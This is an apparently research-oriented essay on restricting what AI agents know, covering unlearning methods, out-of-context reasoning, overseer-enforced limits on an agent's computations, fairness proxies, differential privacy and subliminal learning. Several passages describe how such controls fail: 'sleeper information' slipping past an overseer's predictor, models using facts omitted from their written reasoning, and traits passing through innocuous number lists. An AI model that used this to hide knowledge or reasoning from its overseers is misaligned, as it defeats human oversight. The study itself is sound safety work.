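(The camera's two reports would need new names, since an agent without the concept can't read them as reports about a server. "Light on" and "light off" would do.)

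This agent forecasts complaints as accurately as an unrestricted agent, and nobody can say it has a belief about the server. But anyone who has the concept it lacks can still compute the credence in the last column from its forecasts.

Such an agent also has a reason to reinvent the concept. A complete table of probabilities for ten yes-or-no signals and one possible complaint needs 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 numbers. If all eleven are independent given S, an agent that has S needs only 23, one for the prior and two for each of the eleven. An agent that learns from examples and has to store what it learns compactly would therefore benefit from introducing a hidden yes-or-no quantity that explains why the signals go together. The agent would have no name for this quantity, but would use it as it would have used the concept of the server.

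### Acting as if it didn't know

Judges sometimes tell a jury to disregard something it has heard. The jurors still know it, but they are supposed to reach the verdict they would have reached without hearing it. An agent under a similar instruction would have a credence of 0.98 in S but still forecast complaints at 0.20. To do this, it would need to know which forecasts depend on the server, so it would have to understand the forbidden subject rather well. Bogen and colleagues make a related point about a filter that stops an image generator from showing users pictures of Spiderman. Even if the developer had removed the character from the generator, the filter would probably have to learn what he looks like to recognize him.

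Language models are not good at following such an instruction. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 settled questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models could have seen the answers. The rest had been settled after all of the training data ended. The models did better on the questions whose answers they could have seen, though they should have done equally well on both groups if they could obey. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall, 91% for business questions, and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress.

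The later questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these, with a Brier score of 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, though GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions that were new to both models. This is only one pair of models, but the result is what we would expect if the remaining advantage came from knowing the answers.

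A model can apparently leave a fact out of its written reasoning while the fact still affects its answer. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff date. Yet the gap in Brier score between the two groups of questions was larger for these models (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

A model can also have information that it never outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a language model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although its internal scoring ranked that answer above every wrong one. This happened on 7.2% of the questions on average. Nobody had told these models to hide anything, so a model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that it doesn't represent that fact.

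### Untraining and unlearning

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Researchers usually call this "machine unlearning", but *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, by Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues, separates two problems covered by that name. In both, the developer supplies a forget set, a collection of training examples. Untraining removes only the influence of those examples, so it resembles a source restriction. Unlearning removes the whole concept that the examples represent, which makes it the field's closest equivalent to a content restriction.

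Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary, so A(D) stands for a spread of possible models. An untraining method U takes a finished model and tries to match the spread that training without F would have produced, written A(D∖F). Under a definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and others, the method succeeds to within two allowances, ε and δ, if for every set R of possible models

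Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell an untrained model from a retrained one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if retraining produces an outcome 30% of the time, untraining must produce it between about 26% and 34% of the time. The condition has the same form as differential privacy, with retraining in place of a database that lacks one person's record.

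For unlearning, the developer needs a second set, E, which contains all the examples in D that show the concept, including those in F. The goal is now to match A(D∖E), even though the method receives only F. The method therefore has to generalize from F to the rest of E, much as a model does when it learns. Triantafillou and colleagues offer this as a sketch and leave open how to measure the match.

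They illustrate the difference with a model that classifies every shape correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies those two circles correctly, because it could have learned about circles from the many others in the training data. It gets the star wrong, since there are fewer other stars to learn from. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and every star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

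How much untraining changes a model depends on how far the model had memorized the examples. A standard measure of memorization is the probability that a model predicts an example's label if it was trained on that example, minus the probability that it does so if it wasn't. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer without having seen the example. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero. If the forget set contains only ordinary photographs, retraining without them would produce much the same model, so correct untraining leaves the model alone. Unlearning the concept "cat" with the same forget set would require a large change to the model.

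Likewise, if a developer perfectly untrained one of fifty textbooks on making a poison, the model would probably know as much about the poison as before. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data where untraining methods failed catastrophically when researchers had found only part of the corruption.

Some researchers might object that the field already distinguishes "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these labels leave it unclear whether they refer to what a method takes in or to what it achieves. Giving a method specific examples may change nothing, remove only the influence of those examples, or remove an entire concept, and it is unclear whether all three would count as data unlearning. To the objection that each paper need only state its own problem clearly, they reply that shared terms would make it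 easier to compare methods and choose suitable tests. The first reply is stronger, because "untraining" and "unlearning" each specify a model that the result should match.

The terminology is not settled. Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to give other goals other names. They would call a method that makes certain outputs less likely "suppression", one that scrambles the model's internal activity on a subject "obfuscation", one that replaces a fact "editing", and one that trains the model to decline "refusal". Most of these concern the model's behavior more than its knowledge.

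Yoon and colleagues also object that requests to forget a subject depend on a policy about where the subject ends. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide whether that includes the relevant chemistry, and forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels or the films based on them. Defining unlearning by the set E doesn't avoid these questions, since somebody has to decide which documents belong in E. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a developer may not be able to list all those documents, and that a partial forget set could fit more than one concept. A general ability such as detecting edges in images may have no natural set to remove.

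### Knowledge that no document contains

Bogen and colleagues distinguish three things that a developer might want to remove from a model. The simplest is observed information, which appeared in the training data, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information did not appear there, but the model can derive it from patterns it learned in training. For example, one document might say that Carlos is going to a birthday party at Susan's house this Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though it could be wrong, since he might attend by video. Higher-order concepts, such as Spiderman, justice and the ability to reason mathematically, combine a lot of both kinds of information. They don't claim a sharp line between latent information and concepts.

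Removing documents before training directly affects only the information those documents contain. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained without in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still produce images of him because he appeared in people's personal photographs in the training data. Finding and removing those photographs too would help.

The sentence about Carlos is harder to deal with. No document says that he will be in Philadelphia, so if E is the set of documents that state this, E is empty. The model to match is then the original one, which can work out where Carlos will be. The developer could instead put the two documents that support the conclusion into E, but removing either would also remove harmless knowledge, and choosing between them is the same problem the agent faced with its bill and its theory.

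Unlearning is therefore still a rule about data, even though it is meant to remove a concept. In the basement example, perfect unlearning would produce the same agent as a perfect topic filter, and that agent could still infer from the electricity bill that there was probably a server.

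## Forbidden conclusions inferred from permitted evidence

An agent under a source restriction may draw any conclusion that its permitted inputs support. In the basement example, the agent may not use the camera, but after seeing a high electricity bill it has a credence of 0.69 that there is a server. Suppose the neighbours complain about noise a month later. A complaint is 16 times as likely with a server as without one, so the agent's odds rise from 2.25 to 1 to 36 to 1, and its credence rises to 0.97. An agent that also used the camera would have reached 0.98 a month earlier, so the rule delayed the conclusion but did not prevent it.

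A designer who objects to the conclusion itself could bar the bill and the complaints too. But a delivery note, or a warm patch on the floor above, might lead the agent to the same conclusion, and each further bar hides things the designer wanted the agent to know. How much the designer has to bar depends on how well the agent puts scattered facts together, an ability researchers have tested in language models.

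### A city known only by its distances

If a developer deletes every statement of a hazardous fact from the training data, evidence for the fact may remain, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a language model could piece together such evidence by itself, an ability they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out-of-context" because none of the evidence is in the prompt when the model answers, and "inductive" because the model has to combine many training examples.

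In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on questions about places with names like "City 50337". The examples gave only distances and compass directions between these places and real cities at least 2,000 km away. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney, which leaves a circle of possible locations. No single example gives the location, but two or three more distances are enough to work it out.

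The places were the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training set had 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each place, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match figures it had memorized. They fine-tuned ten models, varying the names, the wording and the order of the examples. Then they asked each model what City 50337 was. None of the training examples contained such a question, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average they named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five. They also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although this required them to work out the country first.

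The ten models and the 25,225 examples belong to this experiment alone. Treutlein and colleagues devised four other tasks, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | single coin flips | how biased each coin was | low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed which of two biases they had trained on |
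| Functions | inputs and outputs of 19 functions | a formula for each function | correct formulas for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | outputs of two functions, with no names | which two functions they were | poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | the hidden values | 80% probability on the right values, on average |

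The coin task shows that evidence can be spread across many training examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. A filter that checked the examples one at a time would find only individual heads or tails, each too little to identify the coin's bias.

The models seem to have drawn their conclusions during training, not when they answered. A GPT-3.5 model without that training essentially failed the locations, coins and parity tasks when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt, again with no written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues caution that they chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and made no special effort to help the model learn from the prompt. Still, a conclusion formed during training leaves no written trace for an overseer to read.

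Treutlein and colleagues also stress that the ability is unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated functions, and results varied a good deal between training runs and with the wording of the question. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to work out anything dangerous in this way, since that would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so this judgement may not hold for later models.

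### Inferring a habit, a period or a name

Later experiments found that models can also infer general facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which Betley and others fine-tuned models to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances the models could then report the pattern, for example by saying "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes similar work in which models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure. Models trained to give bird names from the nineteenth century began to act in other ways as if they were in that century. A developer who wanted to hide from a model what period its texts came from would have to remove much more than the dates.

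Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models could reason from observations to the best explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Somebody who sees a wet lawn and infers that it has rained is reasoning this way. The researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, which described its habits but included no examples of its replies.

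The researchers then gave the models a conversation containing replies in one of the three styles and asked the models for their name. GPT-4o often inferred from German replies that it was Pangolin. Neither model did well with the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of words beginning with vowels. The models were better at describing the behaviour, but they could do that from the conversation alone.

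In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A version already trained on the chatbot descriptions learned this pattern more strongly than one that wasn't. So descriptions in one part of the training data can change what a model learns from examples in another part, even when no document connects the two.

All the evidence so far comes from fine-tuning, where the examples are numerous, similar and mostly about one thing. Nobody in these experiments removed a real fact from the data used for a model's original training, or pretraining, and then checked whether the model worked it out anyway. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that working out a missing fact might be harder in pretraining, because the data contains many irrelevant documents, or easier, because its variety could help a model generalize. The City 50337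 experiment also depended on pretraining, since the models had already learned where Paris was. A filter would have to anticipate everything a model might infer from the permitted documents with the help of the rest of its training data.

### Forgetting a mother means forgetting a father or a husband

A content restriction has to block every inference that leads to the barred belief. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines this requirement exactly for facts that follow from one another by fixed rules.

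They write each fact as two things and a relation between them, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). Let K be the set of facts that a model knows and R a set of rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) consists of K together with everything that follows from K when somebody applies the rules again and again until they produce nothing new. If a developer wants to remove a target fact k, and the method actually removes a set of facts U, then the method "deeply unlearns" k if

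k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

The condition is that nobody can deduce the target from the remaining facts. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it removes the target but leaves facts that imply it.

Their example has three facts:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross (the target).
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. If the model forgets only the target fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child, anyone who gets the other two facts out of it can deduce the target again. The model must therefore also forget either who Wyatt's father is or who Camila's husband is. This gives two minimal removal sets, each containing the target and one of the other facts. A set is minimal if restoring any part of it would make the target deducible again. The definition doesn't favour either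 set, just as the theory of belief contraction didn't determine whether the agent should doubt its bill or its theory of power use.

The choice of which fact to forget can affect how much the model loses. Suppose it also knows that Xavier's wife is Camila and can infer from this that Camila's husband is Xavier. To forget the marriage, it has to lose both facts. If it instead forgets who Wyatt's father is, it can keep both.

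In a larger family there are more ways to deduce each fact, and many of the supporting facts follow from others in turn. Wu and colleagues look for removal sets by repeating a few steps:

1. Remove the target, then find every combination of facts that implies it.
2. Unless a combination has already lost a member, remove one of its facts at random.
3. Treat each fact removed in this way as a new target, so that the model can't deduce it again either.
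4. Once no combinations are left, put back every fact whose removal turned out to be unnecessary.

The random choices lead to different sets on different runs. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their test data. Removing some of these facts can require removing more than ten others.

The test data contain 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, all for 100 imaginary people. The family relationships are connected by 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on all the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target fact. Negative preference optimization makes the target less likely than it was in the original model, while limiting how far the new model can drift. The task vector method overtrains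 a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts the model's next-word probabilities rather than its weights.

Wu and colleagues scored each attempt on two measures. Recall is |U ∩ U*| / |U*|, where U is the set of removed facts and U* is the minimal set that U comes closest to covering. It gives the fraction of U* that was removed. Accuracy is the proportion of facts outside U* that the model retains. An ideal method would score 1 on both.

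No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest. Once its recall was at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, so the model had lost about 160 of its roughly 700 other facts in an attempt to remove one. At that level of recall, the Who's Harry Potter method kept at most 21% of the other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so the difficulty came from having to remove supporting facts as well. The three better methods scored higher on the two larger models, by about 0.1 or more. On those models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which are closer to the target.

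A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. Preventing deduction of the target requires removing at least one complete minimal set of facts, which gives a recall of 1. At any lower recall, somebody with the remaining facts and the rules could still deduce the target. In the Camila example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of 0.5, even though the target can still be deduced.

The rules for deducing who is whose child also leave out some of the evidence, including surnames and birthplaces. Most of the imaginary people have their father's surname, and many were born in the same state as a parent. So when the model forgets that Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father, their surname still suggests that he might be. The accuracy score also rewards the model for remembering birthplaces. Outside this imaginary family, the rule about husbands and fathers would be wrong about stepchildren,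 so knowing that Camila's husband is Wyatt's father would only make it likely that Wyatt is her child. Most of what a real model knows supports its conclusions in this weaker way, so a content restriction based on deduction alone would miss many of the ways to infer a barred belief.

### Cutting the paths to Ginny Weasley

Wu and colleagues knew all the facts and rules because they had written them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to facts that models had learned in ordinary training, mostly about characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly, and can infer the relationship from that.

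Their method, DUMIC, first prompts the model for facts about Ron, then about each person named in its answers, until some of the chains of facts reach Ginny. A tool called the Jacobian lens adds names that it finds in the model's intermediate layers but that are missing from its answers. A second language model then checks which chains support the target, and DUMIC discards any chain that includes a fact that isn't in the first model's knowledge. Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove by finding the set with the lowest total weight that includes at least one fact from every remaining chain, a standard math problem called a minimum cut. A fact has more weight if the model's confidence in it is higher. If several chains all rely on Arthur being Ginny's father, for example, that one fact may weigh less than a set made up of a different fact from each chain.

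Wang and colleagues tested this on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using five unlearning methods and 100 target facts per model. They scored each supporting path 1 if the model got any fact in the path wrong or had no confidence in it. Otherwise, the score was the fraction by which the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact fell. They also checked how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five methods.

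| What the method tried to remove | Qwen: forgetting score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: forgetting score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555–0.839 | 0.854–0.948 | 0.107–0.568 | 0.888–0.976 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.937–0.965 | 0.613–0.742 | 0.208–1.000 | 0.000–0.940 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883–0.936 | 0.745–0.891 | 0.491–0.700 | 0.844–0.948 |

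Removing the minimum cut gave a higher forgetting score than removing the targets alone for all five methods on both models. The best result came from combining negative preference optimization with further training on facts the model was supposed to keep. On Qwen this raised the forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.883, while the share of nearby answers that stayed the same fell from 0.948 to 0.891. The model did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

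The percentages overstate the gains on Gemma. The largest, 359%, is a rise from 0.107 to 0.491, and with that method the model's score on the reasoning test fell from 0.744 to 0.590. Wang and colleagues note that a low starting point inflates such figures. The perfect scores of 1.000 on Gemma aren't successes either, because the two methods that produced them tried to remove all the supporting facts and left the model with a score of zero on reasoning and none of its old answers about nearby facts.

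These results don't show that DUMIC has passed the test that the earlier methods failed, because the two papers use different facts, models and scores. Wang and colleagues also average over paths, but recovering a fact takes only one. On Qwen there were 3,197 known paths to the 100 targets, or about 32 for each. If a score of 0.926 meant that 7.4% of the paths had survived untouched, the average target would still have about two. The surviving paths might instead be weakened, or might all lead to a few targets, but a developer can't tell from an average which targets are safe.

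DUMIC can also cut only the paths it finds. On Gemma it found 1,376 usable paths, while a search of the researchers' own map of relationships in the novels found 2,794. Without the Jacobian lens it would have found 828, so a developer who relied on the model's output alone would have missed many of them. The method also works less well when there is more to forget. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the paths to the added targets. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of training that changes far fewer numbers in the model, the scores with the minimum cut ranged from −0.051 to 0.789. A negative score means that the model became more confident of the supporting facts on average.

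### Conclusions reached by thought alone

Some conclusions are quick to infer, such as that two people with the same parents are siblings. Others take a great deal of work, and an agent can have all the premises for years before it draws them. Jago (2006) points out in *Imagine the Possibilities* that modelling information as a set of possibilities, which caused the trouble with 333, also implies that the logical consequences of what an agent knows can't be informative to it. This conflicts with the fact that people learn things by doing sums.

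Restricting an AI's sources doesn't limit what it can learn by reasoning from the evidence it is allowed, because reasoning requires no new input. The post *failures of throttling logical information*, on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, gives an extreme case. After talking to a programmer for a while, an idealized agent with vast computing power could eventually find that programmer inside an accurate simulation of the universe. It could then predict what the programmer would do, even if its designer had allowed it hardly any observations.

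The post therefore considers limiting the results of the agent's computations as well. Let H be a computation whose result the agent must not be able to predict, such as how a certain person would answer a question. Let K be the list of results that the agent already has. An overseer has a good predictor, P, which assigns credences to the results of computations that nobody has run yet. When the agent asks to run a computation X with the result x, the overseer compares

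P(H | K) with P(H | K ∪ {X = x}).

The overseer refuses if learning x would make P's predictions about H much more certain or more accurate. This is a content restriction on H, enforced one computation at a time.

TsviBT (2016) explains in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* how this measure differs from the usual one. Suppose X and Y are unrelated, difficult computations that each give 0 or 1, and Z is 1 if exactly one of them gives 1. A predictor that can't work out either result gives each possible value of Z a credence of 0.5. If it learns that Y is 1, it can devote all its effort to X, and its credence in the correct value of Z might rise to 0.8. Y therefore carries information about Z for a reasoner with limited time, even though Y on its own carries none in ordinary information theory.

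The measure should also catch disguised computations, because it depends on what a result helps P predict, not on how the code is written. But it assumes a theory of how a predictor should update its credences when it learns the result of a computation. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Open problem* that logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims before they are proved, solves much of the problem of logical uncertainty but doesn't make clear how a predictor should make this update.

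Even with such a theory, a result that is harmless when the agent stores it can become informative later, which the post calls sleeper information. Suppose the agent mustn't find out whether 8,051 is prime. It asks to compute 90², which is 8,100, and then 8,100 − 8,051, which is 49. A predictor with very little time finds no connection with the question, so the overseer approves both. Given a bit longer, the predictor finds that 49 is 7², so 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97 and isn't prime. The agent's stored results haven't changed, only the time available to analyze them.

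The overseer can't solve this by keeping the predictor's time short, because a longer list takes longer to read. But with too much time, the predictor in the example could divide 8,051 by each prime up to 83 and settle the question without the agent's list. Nothing the agent computed could then change the predictor's credence, so the overseer would judge every computation uninformative and approve all of them. The overseer therefore needs a predictor that can foresee whatever the agent might infer from its results but can't work out the forbidden answer by itself.

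The measure also conflicts with asking the agent to do anything useful for people. Suppose the agent has to find a cure for cancer, and H is whether a certain doctor would approve a proposed treatment. Before the agent starts, the predictor may give a randomly chosen proposal almost no chance of approval. If the agent finds an effective treatment, the predictor will give that treatment a much higher chance. The search has therefore produced information about the doctor, even if the agent never tried to model her. An overseer that strictly limited such information would have to veto the search for a cure, even though that was the agent's task.

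## Correlated signals and hidden carriers of information

A high electricity bill makes it more likely that there is a server in the basement but doesn't prove it. A designer can measure how much such permitted signals reveal by using mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another on average.

### Counting the bits

The calculation starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty. An agent with credence p in a yes-or-no claim has an entropy, in bits, of

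H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the agent's credence in a claim is 0 bits if the agent is certain and 1 bit if its credence is 0.5. The agent's initial credence in S, the claim that there is a server, is 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

The mutual information between S and a signal is the entropy before the agent sees the signal minus the average entropy afterwards. Of the 1,000 houses, 260 have a high bill, and 180 of those have a server, so after a high bill the agent's credence is 0.69 and its entropy is 0.89 bits. The other 740 houses have a low bill, and only 20 of those have a server, so after a low bill the agent's credence is 0.03 and its entropy is 0.18 bits. The average entropy is 0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18 = 0.36 bits, so the bill provides 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits of information about S.

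A high bill makes the agent less certain whether there is a server, because a probability of 0.69 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is. The bill is still informative on average, because a low one almost rules out a server.

| What the agent sees | Information about S |
|---|---|
| Camera | 0.49 bits |
| Bill | 0.36 bits |
| Noise complaint, or none | 0.35 bits |
| Camera and bill | 0.59 bits |
| Bill and noise complaint, or none | 0.51 bits |

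The camera and the bill partly repeat each other, so together they supply less information than the sum of their separate amounts. An agent that can read the bill therefore loses only 0.23 bits when the camera is barred, rather than the 0.49 bits the camera supplies alone. If the agent also learns whether the neighbours complained, it has slightly more information about the server than the camera alone would give.

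A source restriction does not limit these amounts. Fixing the agent's credence in S at 0.2 does not limit them either if its other outputs still reveal information about the server. For example, the complaint forecasts of the agent without the concept of a server carried the full 0.59 bits. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit the mutual information between S and everything the agent outputs.

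### Taking gender out of a job application

This problem has been studied most in algorithmic fairness, where the barred information is a protected attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The obvious way to stop a program from using the attribute is to leave it out of the data. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", and it is a source restriction on one column of a table.

Removing explicit references to a fact often fails to hide it, because other details can reveal it. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, describe a recruitment tool that Amazon built in 2014. Most of its training data came from men, and it penalized words commonly associated with women. Removing explicit references to gender didn't help, because other details, such as attendance at an all-female college, still indicated gender. Amazon eventually abandoned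 the tool.

A permitted signal that correlates with the barred information is called a proxy. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives a person's location as an example, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds names on a résumé and browsing histories. Developers often try to remove proxies too, but a browsing history reveals gender through a combination of visits, so there may be no single item to delete. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, notes that a proxy can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognized it as one. People can also use proxies deliberately, as in redlining, where lenders refuse business to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

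The alternative is to restrict the program's outputs. Let Z be the protected attribute, Y the thing the program should predict and Ŷ its prediction. Xu and Strohmer require that nobody can infer anything about Z from Ŷ beyond what they already knew, which means that the mutual information I(Ŷ; Z) is zero. To approach this in practice, they train the program to minimize

(1 − λ) · C(Y; Ŷ, Z) + λ · I(Ŷ; Z),

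where C is the cost of its errors and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the program only tries to be accurate. With λ = 1, it only tries to hide the attribute, which it could do by giving everybody the same prediction.

A limit on mutual information also limits how often anyone can guess the attribute correctly. In the basement example, somebody who always guesses "no server" is right about 80% of the houses. If the agent's outputs carry no more than 0.01 bits about S, Fano's inequality implies that no method of guessing S from them can be right more than about 80.5% of the time. For outputs that carry 0.36 bits, like the bill, the limit is about 93%. Guesses based on the bill are right 90% of the time.

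The amount of accuracy lost depends on how closely the outcome being predicted is tied to the attribute. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. If the predictions are independent of gender, the program has to predict a high income for the same share of both groups. If that share is 20%, the program must be wrong about at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. No other share gives a lower total, so even a program that could have predicted every income perfectly loses at least ten percentage points of accuracy.

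Xu and Strohmer measured the trade-off between accuracy and hiding the attribute on four datasets, and plotted it as curves because it changes with λ. One task was to predict income without revealing gender, using data on 48,842 people, and another was to predict reoffending without revealing race, using data on 5,300. On both, their method gave the best trade-off of the methods they compared. It did slightly worse than another method on the other two datasets, which covered bank customers and photographs of faces.

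The same formula can enforce something close to a source restriction if Z records whether an example comes from a pool that includes the data to be forgotten. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and Strohmer used it to remove the effect of a set of images, mostly of the digit 3, from a program that reads handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images fell from 97.8% to 97.4%, compared with 97.6% for a program retrained without the set. The loss was small partly because the restriction did not bar the program from recognizing a 3.

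Unlike unawareness, restricting outputs has the practical drawback that the program must be given the protected attribute to learn how to hide it. Xu and Strohmer's version needs the attribute in use as well as in training. An organization that doesn't hold this information might guess it from other data, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be independent of the best available guess without being independent of the attribute.

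A lender might have 200 applicants, 100 from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. It guesses each applicant's group and is right 80% of the time. It then approves 50 of the 100 people assigned to each group, which looks fair. But the 50 approved from the supposed group A could all belong to A, while the 50 from the supposed group B could include all 20 members of A it misclassified. The true approval rates would then be 70% for A and 30% for B.

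### The height of Terry Gross

Even outputs that carry no information about a secret may reveal it to somebody who has a hint. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal.

Her example treats people's exact heights as highly sensitive. Suppose a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and there is no other practical way to learn them. An observer knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This hint alone reveals relatively little, but once the observer looks up the average, they know Gross's exact height.

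It makes no difference whether Gross is in the database. Dwork showed more generally that in any reasonable setting, some piece of information is harmless by itself but breaches somebody's privacy when combined with the published data, even if the publisher adds noise. A useful database has to tell people something they didn't know, and someone with the right hint can combine it with whatever the database tells them to learn something private.

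In the simplest case, a secret and a published answer are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they are independent. The hint is whether the two match. The answer and the hint each carry 0 bits about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. Limiting the mutual information between outputs and a secret therefore protects the secret only from people without such hints. Xu and Strohmer note that further processing of the outputs cannot add information about the secret, but combining them with a hint can, because the hint contains information that the outputs don't.

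Differential privacy gives up on Dalenius's goal and limits the effect of each person's record instead. As a formula, its allowance of ε means that if two databases D and D′ differ in one record, the publishing procedure M must satisfy, for every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

Suppose the database contains the heights of 10,000 Lithuanian women, all between 50 and 80 inches. Changing one record moves the average by at most 30/10,000 = 0.003 inches. A common method achieves differential privacy by adding random noise with an average size of 0.003/ε, which is 0.03 inches for ε = 0.1. The published average discloses almost nothing about any one participant's record, but it is still precise enough to reveal Gross's height to an observer who has the hint.

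Differential privacy's guarantee covers the source rather than what people may conclude, because the publisher controls how much each record affects the result but doesn't know what other information observers have. The publisher can therefore promise people that taking part will add almost nothing to their risk.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Proxies are a problem for source restrictions because harmless-looking inputs can support a barred conclusion. But some inputs influence an AI in ways nobody could detect by reading them, and in those cases barring sources may be safer than barring beliefs.

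In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the rest. When the teacher had been told to love owls, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal, even though that instruction was not in its fine-tuning data.

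Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with several animals, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, then asked each student 50 questions about favourite animals, 20 times each. A student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA named cats in 87% of its answers. When all the weights could change freely, the figure was only 3%, but such students also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 sequences.

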